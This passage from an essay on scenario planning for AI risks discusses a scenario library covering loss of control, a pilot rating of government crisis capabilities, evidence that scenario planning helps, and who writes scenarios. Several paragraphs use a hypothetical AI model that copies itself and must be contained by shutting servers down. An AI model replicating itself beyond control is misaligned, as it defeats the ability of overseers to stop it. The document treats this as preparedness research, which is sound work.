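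To avoid this, the researchers sort scenarios by three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intends the harm. For each of four threats (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks), they look for one scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers. Raters then judge whether each government capability would help in each scenario, how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others. They also judge whether officials could improvise the capability in time and whether anything could replace it.

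In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. All but one generally needed preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might adopt. When the team counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, however, mobilising institutions almost dropped out of the ranking and containing deployed systems came first. The researchers don't put much weight on these rankings. For the copied model, the results suggest that a government should decide now which agency is in charge, which takes little effort, and obtain the legal power to have servers shut down, which is harder.

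The library's four kinds of threat are all severe, and none involves biased or faulty public services. Mengesha and colleagues admit that when nobody assigns weights to scenarios, the choice of scenarios does so implicitly. A government that used this library alone could therefore neglect present harms without deciding to. To avoid this, it could add a case in which a benefits agency's software wrongly stops payments to 40,000 families. As with the copied model, officials would have to find the faulty system, order it shut down and keep the service running without it. The benefits case would also require compensation for the families, while the copied model might require help from foreign cloud companies. A sensible first step is to fund the abilities that both cases require.

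### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

The few controlled studies are fairly encouraging. In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, a sign that they had become less overconfident. Schoemaker suggested that the conjunction fallacy, which makes detailed stories seem more likely than they are, offsets people's excessive confidence in the future they already expect. This helps only if people start out overconfident. Someone who already fears a runaway machine may need a detailed story in which the machine stays under control.

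Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that a full scenario-planning exercise improved participants' decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the wording of the options changes. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues later ran field experiments with people who plan transport investments. Planners who considered a single scenario became more or less favourable to an investment depending on how well it did in that scenario, while those who considered several tended to prefer more flexible options. A cabinet that reads only AI 2027 might likewise favour policies that would help in a race with China.

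These experiments dealt with business and transport, where people know roughly what can go wrong, and they measured judgments made soon afterwards. They can't show whether a plan helps when a crisis comes ten years later. Britain's influenza plan is a warning against narrow planning, but nobody knows how the country would have coped with COVID-19 without a pandemic plan.

The case for using the three methods on AI rests on argument, a mathematical model and a small pilot. A government could test the methods without waiting for a catastrophe by having half its departments work through the copied-model scenario, then holding an unannounced drill for all of them with a different emergency. If the trained departments found out sooner than the others who had the authority to shut down a system, the exercise would have taught them something useful beyond the scenario.

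### Who writes the scenarios

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only AI safety papers imagined the world after general AI arrives, but that the field almost never used methods for involving the people whom a technology affects. Those methods were a strength of AI ethics research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) proposes shared research programmes and venues for the two fields. That would help researchers learn from each other, but many of the people affected, such as nurses and benefit claimants, don't attend academic conferences.

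The planning methods have the same gap. The people Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to recruit are all experts: econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and specialists in complex systems. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, and researchers directed, checked and revised the text. In the capability pilot, the research team did the rating itself, though it hopes to recruit a larger and more diverse panel. Underwriters are good at estimating the cost of a closed hospital, but a person who loses benefits for three months may go hungry without anyone filing an insurance claim.

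Outsiders could correct mistakes of both fact and emphasis. In the health-service scenario, a ward nurse would know which tasks staff could still do by hand if the machine shut down, and a patient with no smartphone would know who already can't get an appointment. The experience of Yahaba's residents, who planned for 2060 on behalf of people not yet born, suggests that ordinary people can do this work if somebody gives them time and a specific question.

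Members of a public panel would need a say in which scenarios enter the library, because if they only comment on finished stories, experts will already have decided what counts as a disaster. But a panel choosing alone might pick mostly dangers that had recently been in the news, so experts would still have to contribute some that nobody on the panel had heard of, including an AI model that copies itself.
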